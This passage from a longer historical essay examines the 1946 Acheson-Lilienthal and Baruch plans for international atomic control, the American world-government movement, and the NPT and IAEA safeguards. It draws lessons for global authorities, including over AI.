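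Ownership by the authority would have made violations much easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine would have been a violation. The consultants called such a mine a "red light", since other countries could act as soon as they saw it, without waiting for evidence of intent. Under an inspection treaty, the mine would have been legal, and somebody would have had to prove that the ore was going into weapons.

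Countries and companies could still do the work that the consultants considered safe. Anyone could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research. Countries and companies could also run small research reactors and some power stations, with a licence and fuel leased from the authority. The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with other material so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. A government that seized the fuel from one of these power stations might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The authority would keep about half of all atomic power, because making the fuel would generate roughly as much electricity as burning it.

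Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the public raised doubts within days, and General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, asked a group of its scientists to review the question. Zaidi and Dafoe write that making fuel safe in this way is not technically possible. That is too sweeping for uranium, since diluted uranium can't be used in a bomb unless it is enriched again, but plutonium is much harder to denature. The authority would therefore have had to run many more power stations itself or watch them closely, which would have brought back the inspection problem.

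The consultants did not expect the authority to defend its plants and stockpiles, because any UN guard would be little more than a token force against the host country's army. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles across several countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain no lasting advantage. The other countries would see the seizure and could take over the plants on their own territory. If the authority suspected a hidden plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in.

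The Acheson–Lilienthal Report did not settle how to punish violators or in what order the United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs. It left the order to the negotiators, on the grounds that this would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work. It did assure Americans that if the plan collapsed at any point, the United States would still be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons. A country in the Soviet position could read that as a promise that it would always be behind.

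### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran adviser to presidents, to present the American plan to the UN commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), opened with the choice between "the quick and the dead" and warned that failure would make every man "the slave of Fear". But Baruch did not trust fear alone to solve the problem, and said that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon.

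Baruch added punishment to the plan. In the copy of his speech kept by the American Institute in Taiwan, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of anyone who broke the agreement. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this could include an atomic attack. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, can each veto its decisions, but Baruch wanted a majority to decide atomic matters so that no country could block the punishment. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of the veto.

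Baruch also insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would reveal where its uranium was before the United States had given up much of value, and the Americans could then stop the process. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto". They also write that Baruch left mining and refining to private industry, but Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, lists uranium mining among the activities the authority would own.

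Baruch may have made the changes because he wanted to be more than a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, to protect American companies, or to limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated. Removing the veto would have done little to limit that damage. If a great power broke the treaty and started making bombs, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could threaten war whether or not the Security Council had voted for it. But accepting this change would have been a major concession for the Soviet government, because a majority of other countries could then lawfully authorise an attack on it.

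### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a rival plan. The three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have required countries to promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and to destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would treat violations as a crime against humanity and punish them under their own laws. The veto would stay, and two UN committees would organise the exchange of scientific information and check that countries complied.

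Critics took this to mean that each government would be left to punish itself. Gromyko told a private meeting in July that they had misunderstood, and that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But a permanent member could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he also called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated", because only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. The American consultants had also concluded that inspection could not guarantee control. They wanted to replace national atomic industries with an international one, while Gromyko would have left them under national control and relied on promises.

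Neither side made concessions over the next six months. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but a US government chronology held by ICAAD places it in the commission, as does Williams.) The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it and could veto it. Talks continued into 1948 with little prospect of success.

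### Who would go first?

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, and both accepted that this would need some international checks, but they disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Evatt sent the Australian government Baruch's exact terms. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Until then, it could keep adding to its stockpile. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, arguing that talks could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the other.

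If the Soviet Union had carried out its side of the plan first, it would have opened its territory to foreign geologists, shut down its bomb programme and given up its veto over punishment. If the Americans had then found fault with the controls and kept their bombs, they would also have had a map of Soviet uranium deposits and a good idea of what to attack, while the Soviet Union would have had no bomb and no quick way of getting one.

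If the Americans had gone first and destroyed their bombs within three months, the Soviet Union could have drawn out the talks about inspection while secretly building a bomb. Even without one, it had a large army in eastern Europe, while the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home. Atomic Archive's short history, *The Baruch Plan*, gives this as a reason the Americans would not give up the bomb before they had adequate controls. Their engineers would still have known how to build another, but doing so would have meant openly breaking the treaty.

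A small calculation shows how much trust either order required. Say that a completed agreement is worth 1 to each side, and that being stranded halfway costs 4. If r is the chance that the other side will do its part, going first makes sense only if

r × 1 > (1 − r) × 4

which means that r must be above 80%. In 1946 neither government trusted the other nearly that much. If they could have split the exchange into ten equal steps, so that a breakdown cost only 0.4, the required trust would have fallen to about 29%.

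The stages of the American plan were very unequal. The Soviet Union would have disclosed its secrets near the beginning, while the United States would have given up its bombs only near the end. More even stages would have been hard to design, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to trade one for one, and nobody can take back information about a uranium deposit once it is disclosed. An American plan from December 1945 was slightly more flexible, allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes presented that version in Moscow, but Baruch did not keep it in his proposal.

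### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust is the most obvious. In the four months before Baruch spoke, the press reported a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline in a dispute over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The American diplomat George Kennan also sent a long telegram from Moscow to Washington, arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Many American officials had stopped believing in cooperation before the negotiations started.

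Stalin may also have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. Williams thinks he would never have accepted a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in the American lead, even for a short time. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, suggests that Stalin never considered international control at all. If so, no order of steps would have worked, and the other explanations matter mostly for deciding how much the Americans were to blame. It is hard to be sure, because the Soviet evidence is much thinner than the American.

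There is better evidence of American insincerity. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch believed that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". But the charge is unfair to the five consultants, who seem to have believed in their plan, and fits the people who took it over much better.

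Muddled policymaking helps to explain why the American offer became harsher between March and June 1946. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. In late 1945 he had shut some powerful members of Congress out of his earlier attempts at international control, and they undermined him. The plan then passed to Baruch, who had not written it and had his own reasons for changing it. Even a gentler offer, however, would have had to overcome Soviet mistrust.

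Secrecy made the Americans overconfident. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and by December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of output. Because the effort was secret, people who doubted his estimate could not examine one of the main reasons for it. Bush and another science adviser, James Conant, had put the American lead at only three or four years, which was much closer. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, just over four years after the first American one and less than three after the commission's vote. A twenty-year monopoly might have seemed worth more than a risky treaty, but that would have been harder to argue if the Americans had known they had less than three years left.

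### Wide support that did not last

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". In 1946 the supporters included most of the scientists who spoke up on atomic policy, much of the public, and officials who cared mainly about American power. Some hoped to prevent a nuclear war, while others wanted to look responsive to public fear and expected that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch's team thought they were offering the most that American security allowed, and preferred no deal to a more generous one.

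Individuals changed their minds as well. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first wanted to share atomic information only in exchange for something substantial, such as freer government in the Soviet Union. By the time he retired in September 1945, he had dropped that condition and was arguing for a direct agreement with the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer, by contrast, had done more than anyone to shape the March plan, but by the middle of 1947 he was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

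It is risky to measure consent by what leaders say, because a politician has almost nothing to lose by endorsing a global authority if he expects another country to reject it, and he may even benefit. The ten governments that voted for the American principles in December 1946 took a similarly small risk. They knew that the Soviet Union could stop the plan, and none of them had to find out whether its own parliament would hand over the country's uranium.

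### Sears on why great powers rarely unite against a shared danger

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied the 1946 failure in his doctoral dissertation, which asked why states so seldom take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. He examined three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. The dissertation's abstract appears on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

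Sears found that the result depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed. They had some chance of acting together when their leaders described the danger as a threat to humanity, but they competed when leaders described it as a threat to the nation, because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". He proposed that three things influence which description prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups on each side of the argument, and leaders' personal beliefs. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The American monopoly was bound to end, Groves had great influence in Washington, and neither Truman nor Stalin was firmly convinced that the bomb called for a global authority.

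Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a fellow researcher, writes that Sears counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as dangers that the great powers had agreed to treat as existential. Sears thought they had failed to agree on the control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, is stricter about nuclear weapons and finds that every attempt to get states to treat them as a common emergency has failed.

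These disagreements matter because there are so few cases that moving one or two would change the pattern. The main finding is also close to circular, since a great-power agreement to act together is nearly the same as the success it is supposed to explain. The three underlying influences are more informative, but three detailed cases are too few to show which influence matters most.

Even so, the successes on Sears's list count against the forecast that fear will lead to a global authority, because none of them produced a body like the one in the American plan. The great powers signed treaties but kept their own laboratories, and the inspectors who now check civil nuclear plants do not own them. So even when great powers agree that a danger threatens everyone, they may not transfer much power.

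The 1946 episode also gives that forecast some support. In less than a year, fear of the bomb turned a global monopoly over uranium from a scientists' proposal into the official policy of the world's strongest country. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for it, but one great power was able to stop it. Anyone who predicts a global authority therefore has to explain why every great power would agree to it, or how one of them could force the rest.

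### A monopoly without an army

If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan, only one organisation could lawfully have owned uranium, produced plutonium or studied atomic explosives. It would also have kept reviewing which work counted as dangerous, so its remit could have grown with new discoveries. Barnard and colleagues saw the danger of such broad control and wrote that attempts to suppress inquiry lead to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". They wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands so that the sacrifices made for security would not seem too great.

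Their version gave little reason to fear a world tyranny. The authority would have had no army and could not have defended its plants against the countries around them. It would not have been a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because any large state could have defied it. Some of its staff might have tried to build a bomb in secret, but they would have been on the territory of governments with far more force. The more likely disaster was the authority's collapse, which would have left countries that had never had a plutonium plant with one on their soil and trained people to run it. The arms race would then have started with more competitors.

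Baruch's version was more threatening because it added punishment that no country could veto. During the transition, only the United States would have had atomic bombs, and the December vote showed it could count on a large majority. A punishment in the name of the UN would in practice have been an American one. Hobson and Corry worry about powerful states that claim to act for humanity, and this would have been a clear example. The danger would have been greatest in the early years, because once the United States had disposed of its bombs, punishing a great power would have meant a conventional war, and each government would have had to decide whether to send soldiers.

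## The campaign for world government after Hiroshima

While diplomats argued about atomic energy at the UN, scientists and campaigners tried to persuade the American public that only a world government could prevent another war. They did well for a few years. By mid-1949, twenty state legislatures had endorsed the idea, but by 1952 supporting it was considered almost disloyal.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe briefly tell this history in their First Things essay, from a 1943 best-seller to a 1963 speech by President Kennedy. They attribute the movement towards one world to fear, which is only partly right.

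### A best-seller from before the bomb

The best-seller was *One World* by Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate for president in 1940, who had flown around the world to meet Allied leaders. Thiel and Wolfe say it became the best-selling work of nonfiction in American history. According to Wittner's *Who's Afraid of World Government?* (2009), it sold two million copies within two years. That was extraordinary at the time, but many later books have sold far more.

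They also say that Willkie argued for the "desirability and inevitability of world government", which overstates his position. *One World* is mostly a travelogue. Willkie wanted the wartime allies to plan the peace together and to end colonial rule, but he drew up no plan for a world state. The charge that he whitewashed Stalin is fairer, although Willkie did describe him as hard and perhaps cruel.

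Those two million copies sold before Hiroshima, when almost no one in America had heard of an atomic bomb. Two world wars had been enough to interest many Americans in a more united world.

### The scientists' warning

*One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), which did rely on fear of the bomb, sold about a twentieth as many copies. It collected essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, with a foreword by Niels Bohr. It was the first publication of the Federation of American Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, and it cost a dollar. One essay described what a single bomb would do to New York, and another explained how hard it would be to stop a missile. TIME's *World War III Preview* recommended the book to "Americans who would like to die a natural death".

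The nine-minute cartoon of the same name shows the devastation a bomb would cause in the United States, then argues that the only defence is for countries to control atomic weapons together, according to the National Film Preservation Foundation's *One World or None*. Raymond Swing, Einstein's ghost-writer, narrated the film.

Thiel and Wolfe say the film presented world government as an immediate necessity. But the line they quote from it is a narrower proposal, that the United Nations "establish a worldwide control of atomic energy". This was also official American policy in 1946.

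The scientists set out to frighten people, but they were right that other countries could build the bomb and that there was no reliable defence against it. Their political views have held up less well. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists writes in the organisation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) that none of the original contributors foresaw the Cold War, and that the world does not need a world government to deal with nuclear dangers.

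### What the advocates wanted

Einstein called for a world government with very few powers. It would have controlled security and could have intervened inside a country only in a few situations that might lead to war. His reason was that "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable", as quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

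The United World Federalists, the main American campaign for world government, formed in February 1947 when several smaller groups merged. It wanted a world government "with limited powers adequate to prevent war", a phrase from its full name. It planned to turn the UN into a federation whose laws would bind everyone, including the Soviet Union. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, puts its membership at about 18,000 when the groups merged and 45,000 in 1949. The 1949 figure was still only about one American adult in two thousand.

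A University of Chicago committee led by the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, went much further. Its 1948 draft constitution proposed a Federal Republic of the World with an elected convention, a president, courts and the power to tax. Hutchins and his colleagues thought peace would not last without justice, so their government had to do more than keep order. Even Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, publicly supported the project, according to a sympathetic essay in Common Dreams. The Chicago draft gives more reason than Einstein's plan to worry that a global authority would keep expanding.

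Oppenheimer's position is harder to classify. Thiel and Wolfe quote him as agreeing that without world government there could be no permanent peace, and that without peace there would be atomic war. The quotation is genuine, but a few lines later in *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) adds that it is "rather difficult to agree" with people who think a full world government is directly possible. He was defending the plan he had helped write for an atomic authority, which he described as a world government in the field of atomic energy only. The Global Governance Forum says that he never supported a world state.

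Oppenheimer hoped that the idea would spread. He wrote that once countries had given up sovereignty in one field, they could do the same in others. Thiel could fairly quote that passage as evidence that a narrow authority might lead to a broad one. But Oppenheimer also expected that any country could destroy the authority by withdrawing, so his version would have been fragile.

### What Americans told the pollsters

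Supporters and opponents of world government could each cite majorities in several polls. The results below come from national cross-sections of American adults.

| Date and pollster | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1945, American Institute of Public Opinion | Put the secret of the bomb under the UN Security Council, or keep it | 17% UN, 71% keep it |
| November 1945, National Opinion Research Center | For defence, rely on making better bombs than anyone else, or on a world organisation to stop their use | 43% better bombs, 48% world organisation |
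| December 1945, National Opinion Research Center | If a world organisation tries to stop the use of atomic bombs, make the UN "a kind of world government" that bans them, or give a world police force bombs and let countries build their own | 54% world government, 31% police force |
| 1946, Gallup | Strengthen the UN "with power to control armed forces of all nations, including the U.S." | 54% in favour |
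| 1946, Roper | Join a world congress with binding decisions, if every other country does | 63% yes, 20% no |

Support was high when people were asked to assume that other countries would also give something up. The Roper question stated this condition explicitly. The December 1945 question asked people to suppose that a world organisation was already trying to stop atomic war, and offered only two ways to do it. Support fell sharply when people were asked about handing over something America already had. Canadians answered similarly. In December 1945, 58% wanted to keep the atomic secret and 32% would have given it to a world government.

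Eberhart (1947) reported on a survey from the summer of 1946 in which interviewers let people explain their answers. It found that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say what the UN was for. Many accepted that the United States should follow the majority of nations in a stronger world organisation. Yet they overwhelmingly opposed UN control of the bomb, which most of them took to mean giving the secret to foreigners.

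The bomb does not seem to have terrified the public. In the same survey, half the people said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Few of the unworried thought the danger was imaginary. Most said they could do nothing about it or had their own affairs to think about, and one told the interviewer, "I let the government worry about it".

Belief in the danger of atomic war was widespread, but it didn't produce much fear. In December 1945, 83% of Americans told pollsters that another world war would bring a very real danger of atomic bombs killing most of the world's city people. People can believe that and still give it little thought from day to day.

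### Resolutions that cost nothing

Politicians were also willing to endorse world government in general terms. In 1946, fifty-three of the sixty-five congressional candidates who answered a questionnaire favoured turning the UN into a world federation. But hundreds of candidates were running that year, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

Robert Lee Humber, a lawyer from North Carolina, lobbied state legislatures almost alone and had persuaded sixteen of them to pass resolutions by 1948. Voters in Massachusetts backed the federalists by nine to one. Connecticut voters backed them by 130,548 to 11,467 in November 1948, although only about a sixth as many people voted on the question as voted for president in the state that day.

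In 1949, ninety-one members of the House, from both parties, introduced a resolution to make world federation a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy. Yoder counts more than a hundred House sponsors in all, and twenty-two in the Senate. The sponsors made up less than a quarter of each chamber, and joining a federation by treaty would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress never adopted the resolution.

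Six states went further and applied for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join a world government, but the campaign needed thirty-two. Soon legislatures began to withdraw their endorsements. The Virginia Senate explained that world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty", which was what the campaign had proposed. Some legislators had apparently voted out of hope, without thinking much about what world government would require.

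### Russell and the threat of war

Oppenheimer wrote that sovereign countries could come under an international authority only by giving up part of their sovereignty or by being conquered. Bertrand Russell was prepared to consider conquest. In the August 1945 article that called for an international authority, he also suggested that America could use its temporary lead to make other countries disarm or join a close alliance. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", he wrote, though he expected the American government to be too scrupulous to try.

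That October, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed inviting the Soviet Union into a confederation. If it refused after time for reflection, he wrote, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In 1946 he recommended pressure "even to the extent of risking war", but thought the Soviet government would almost certainly give way.

By May 1948 Russell was less optimistic. He told Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war, although he hoped he was wrong. He expected such a war to devastate western Europe but still thought it worth fighting: "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established."

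After newspapers reported a speech he gave that November as a call for war, Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had wanted the democracies to be ready to use force, not to attack at once. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war "a Communist invention". When the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked him in 1959 whether he had supported it, Russell said that this was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He explained that he had forgotten his earlier statements until people showed them to him.

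Historians disagree about what to call Russell's position. The biographer Ronald Clark treats it as a policy that Russell held for years rather than a slip. The philosopher Ray Perkins argues that Russell recommended a threat, which is different from recommending a war. That description fits the 1946 article reasonably well, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter to Marseille, in which Russell expected the other side to refuse and so was no longer relying on a threat.

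Russell's reasoning shows how fear of catastrophe could produce a global authority without everyone's consent. If an atomic war is nearly certain once both sides have bombs, a smaller war beforehand can look like the lesser evil. The argument also depends on victory producing a stable authority and on the defeated country never rebuilding. The resulting government would have begun as an American empire. No American government adopted the policy, and the first Soviet bomb test removed most of its appeal. Russell returned to the subject in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), which includes a chapter on why people dislike world government.

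### From respectable to subversive

The federalists' best year was 1949, well into the Cold War. After the Korean War began in June 1950, many Americans saw a world government that included the Soviet Union as a plan to share power with the enemy. That year, patriotic societies and the Veterans of Foreign Wars told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United World Federalists were subversive. The House Un-American Activities Committee investigated them, and Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies attacked "one-worlders". In 1952 a spending law included a clause, added by Senator Pat McCarran, that denied money to federal agencies promoting "one-world government or one-world citizenship".

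The charge of communism was absurd, since Moscow radio had called Cord Meyer, the first president of the United World Federalists, the "fig leaf of American imperialism", and Meyer joined the CIA in 1951. But the accusation was frightening, and the federalists spent much of their energy denying it. They said they barred Communists from membership, and in 1951 they accepted a partial federation if the Soviet Union would not join. Membership fell from about 40,000 in 1951 to 17,000 in 1956.

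Yoder blames the federalists themselves. He thinks they lost their nerve and turned a case against nationalism into a case for American foreign policy. That may explain why the movement became dull, but even a braver movement would have had nothing to offer a public that did not trust the Soviet Union to keep any agreement.

Fear of the bomb may never have produced real consent to world government. Polls on keeping the atomic secret support this reading, since they date from 1945 and 1946, before the Korean War and McCarthy. Alternatively, fear of the bomb may have produced consent until fear of communism displaced that earlier fear. This second reading fits the timing of the campaign's collapse better, and explains why legislators who had voted for world government in 1948 were ashamed of it by 1951.

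The first reading explains more. Distrust of the Soviet Union was already strong while the movement was growing. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) found that the share of Americans who expected another war within ten years rose from 36% in September 1946 to 48% in April 1947. Fear of the bomb and fear of the Soviet Union were also hard to separate, because an American who worried about an atomic attack was mostly worrying about a Russian one. The Korean War and McCarthyism then made it risky to support world government, and most supporters had never felt strongly about it.

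Fear led Americans to accept a stronger national government in these years, including a peacetime draft and loyalty checks on federal employees. Meyer had warned in 1947 that constant preparation for war would concentrate power inside the United States.

### Kennedy in 1963

Thiel and Wolfe say that the Cold War halted the one-world project until Kennedy "got cold feet" after the Cuban Missile Crisis and revived it in a speech at American University in Washington in June 1963. They quote him accurately. Kennedy did want to develop the UN into a "genuine world security system" that could settle disputes and create the conditions for abolishing arms, a goal that a world federalist could have endorsed.

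Kennedy's administration had already published a disarmament programme in September 1961, thirteen months before the Cuban missile crisis, that ended with a UN peace force no state could challenge. His speech at American University in June 1963 was in some ways more cautious. He asked for a gradual change in human institutions and said that there was no "grand or magic formula" for peace. A treaty that summer banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it created no new authority, and any country could withdraw with three months' notice.

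## The treaties and inspectors that limit the spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Fear of such a world led most governments to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty and its inspections are the nearest thing to a global authority that nuclear fear has produced. Almost every country has joined the treaty, but each chose to do so and may leave.

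### An unequal bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and must promise never to make or accept nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check all its nuclear material.

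In return, the five agree not to give anyone else the bomb. All parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and should help one another to get it. They also promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming. That promise has no deadline, and the treaty doesn't require the five to accept inspections.

Indian officials have called this arrangement nuclear apartheid, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Most other countries understandably did, since a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same, even if the Americans and Russians keep theirs.

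Article III also requires inspections to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the countries that accept them.

### From declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the UN. Unlike the authority in the failed plan of 1946, it only checks plants that belong to governments and companies. Its checks, known as safeguards, work in five steps:

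1. Declaration: a government lists all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each nuclear facility.
2. Accounting: operators record what enters and leaves, and regularly measure what they have.
3. Inspection: inspectors compare the records with the material. They weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.
4. Report: the agency's Director General reports any problem to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
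5. Referral: if the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing.

The accounting step relies on one subtraction:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 8,050 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If it has only 440 kg, 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes could be enough for a bomb. But if the plant can measure what passes through it only to within 1%, the error could be about 80 kg. The missing 10 kg may be theft or only measurement error, so inspectors also need seals and cameras.

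In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities. It had full safeguards agreements in force with 182 countries, according to its summary. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### What the inspectors cannot do

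Inspectors can miss a bomb programme that a country doesn't declare, as happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraqi scientists ran a large secret bomb programme, partly in buildings close to the ones being inspected. The agency responded in 1997 with an "additional protocol" that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, and 137 of the 182 countries with full agreements had accepted it by the end of 2024.

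Even with the protocol, inspectors can't enter a country that keeps them out. They have no police force and no power to punish anyone. They mostly track nuclear material, so they may miss people who design a warhead on a computer. A 2025 IAEA report also says the agency can no longer reach any conclusion about some countries with very little nuclear material, because their agreements still follow an old text that limits what inspectors may check.

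People who want a similar agency for AI often overlook how easily a determined government can defy this one.

In almost seventy years, the IAEA has gained better access to nuclear sites, but it has not gained an army, the power to tax or control over anything else. This is evidence against Oppenheimer's hope, and many critics' fear, that a narrow authority would steadily grow into a broad one. The evidence is weak, however, because governments never gave the agency much sovereignty to begin with.

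### North Korea and the right to leave

Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain its reasons. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely but kept this right, so the extension did not give anyone permanent authority over them.

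North Korea is the only country to have announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 it declared its plutonium to the IAEA, whose inspectors found that the figures didn't match their samples. When they asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended it in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect.

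A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but didn't resolve questions about its earlier nuclear activities. By September 2000, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that it would need three or four years to check North Korea's original declaration, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), and North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium programme. Three months later, North Korea left the treaty, arguing that only one day remained of the notice period from its earlier announcement that it would withdraw. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

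The Security Council responded with several rounds of sanctions, which made North Korea poorer but did not make it disarm. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that watched for violations.

The right to leave makes it very hard for the NPT to become a tyranny, but also makes it weakest against the governments that most want a bomb. To stop North Korea, an authority would have needed the power to keep a country in the treaty against its will. Anyone who worries about the permanence step should probably prefer the treaty as it is and accept that it will sometimes fail.

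### Why nine and not twenty?

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Seven had them by 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

Kennedy had said "unless we are successful", so his figures were a warning about what might happen if governments failed to act. Governments did act, so it is hard to tell whether the warning was too pessimistic or whether it worked. Scholars offer several explanations for the gap between his figures and the outcome, but they have no agreed way to determine how much each explanation accounts for.

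In a 2016 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu gave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty substantial credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They found that countries that had ratified it were less likely to seek the bomb, even after adjusting for the fact that countries with no interest in one are more likely to sign. That adjustment is difficult because nobody can directly observe how much a government wants a bomb.

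Others give more credit to alliances, and especially to American pressure. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that countries with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to seek their own weapons. A protector can also threaten to withdraw its protection. Gene Gerzhoy argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions partly because the Americans might otherwise have left it undefended, and the United States later used similar threats to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But alliances don't always work, since Britain and France both built bombs while they were American allies.

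Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that most leaders never wanted nuclear weapons. He thinks only an unusual leader decides to build them, one who both fears a particular enemy and is very proud of the nation's ability to stand up to it. Etel Solingen puts more weight on economics, arguing that governments that rely on foreign trade and investment have more to lose by building nuclear weapons.

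Restraint began before the treaty, so the treaty can't explain all of it. Sweden had been losing interest in its own bomb since about 1960. I suspect that alliances and national choices kept most countries from starting, and that the treaty then made it easier for them to trust one another and harder to change course. In Hymans's account, fear also has the opposite effect from the one Thiel describes, because a frightened leader builds a national bomb and does not want to hand power to a global body.

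### Laws for every country

The Security Council came closer to acting as a world government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required every country to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them shelter. In April 2004, after investigators had exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear equipment, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540. The resolution required every country to outlaw any attempt by private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard dangerous materials and control their export.

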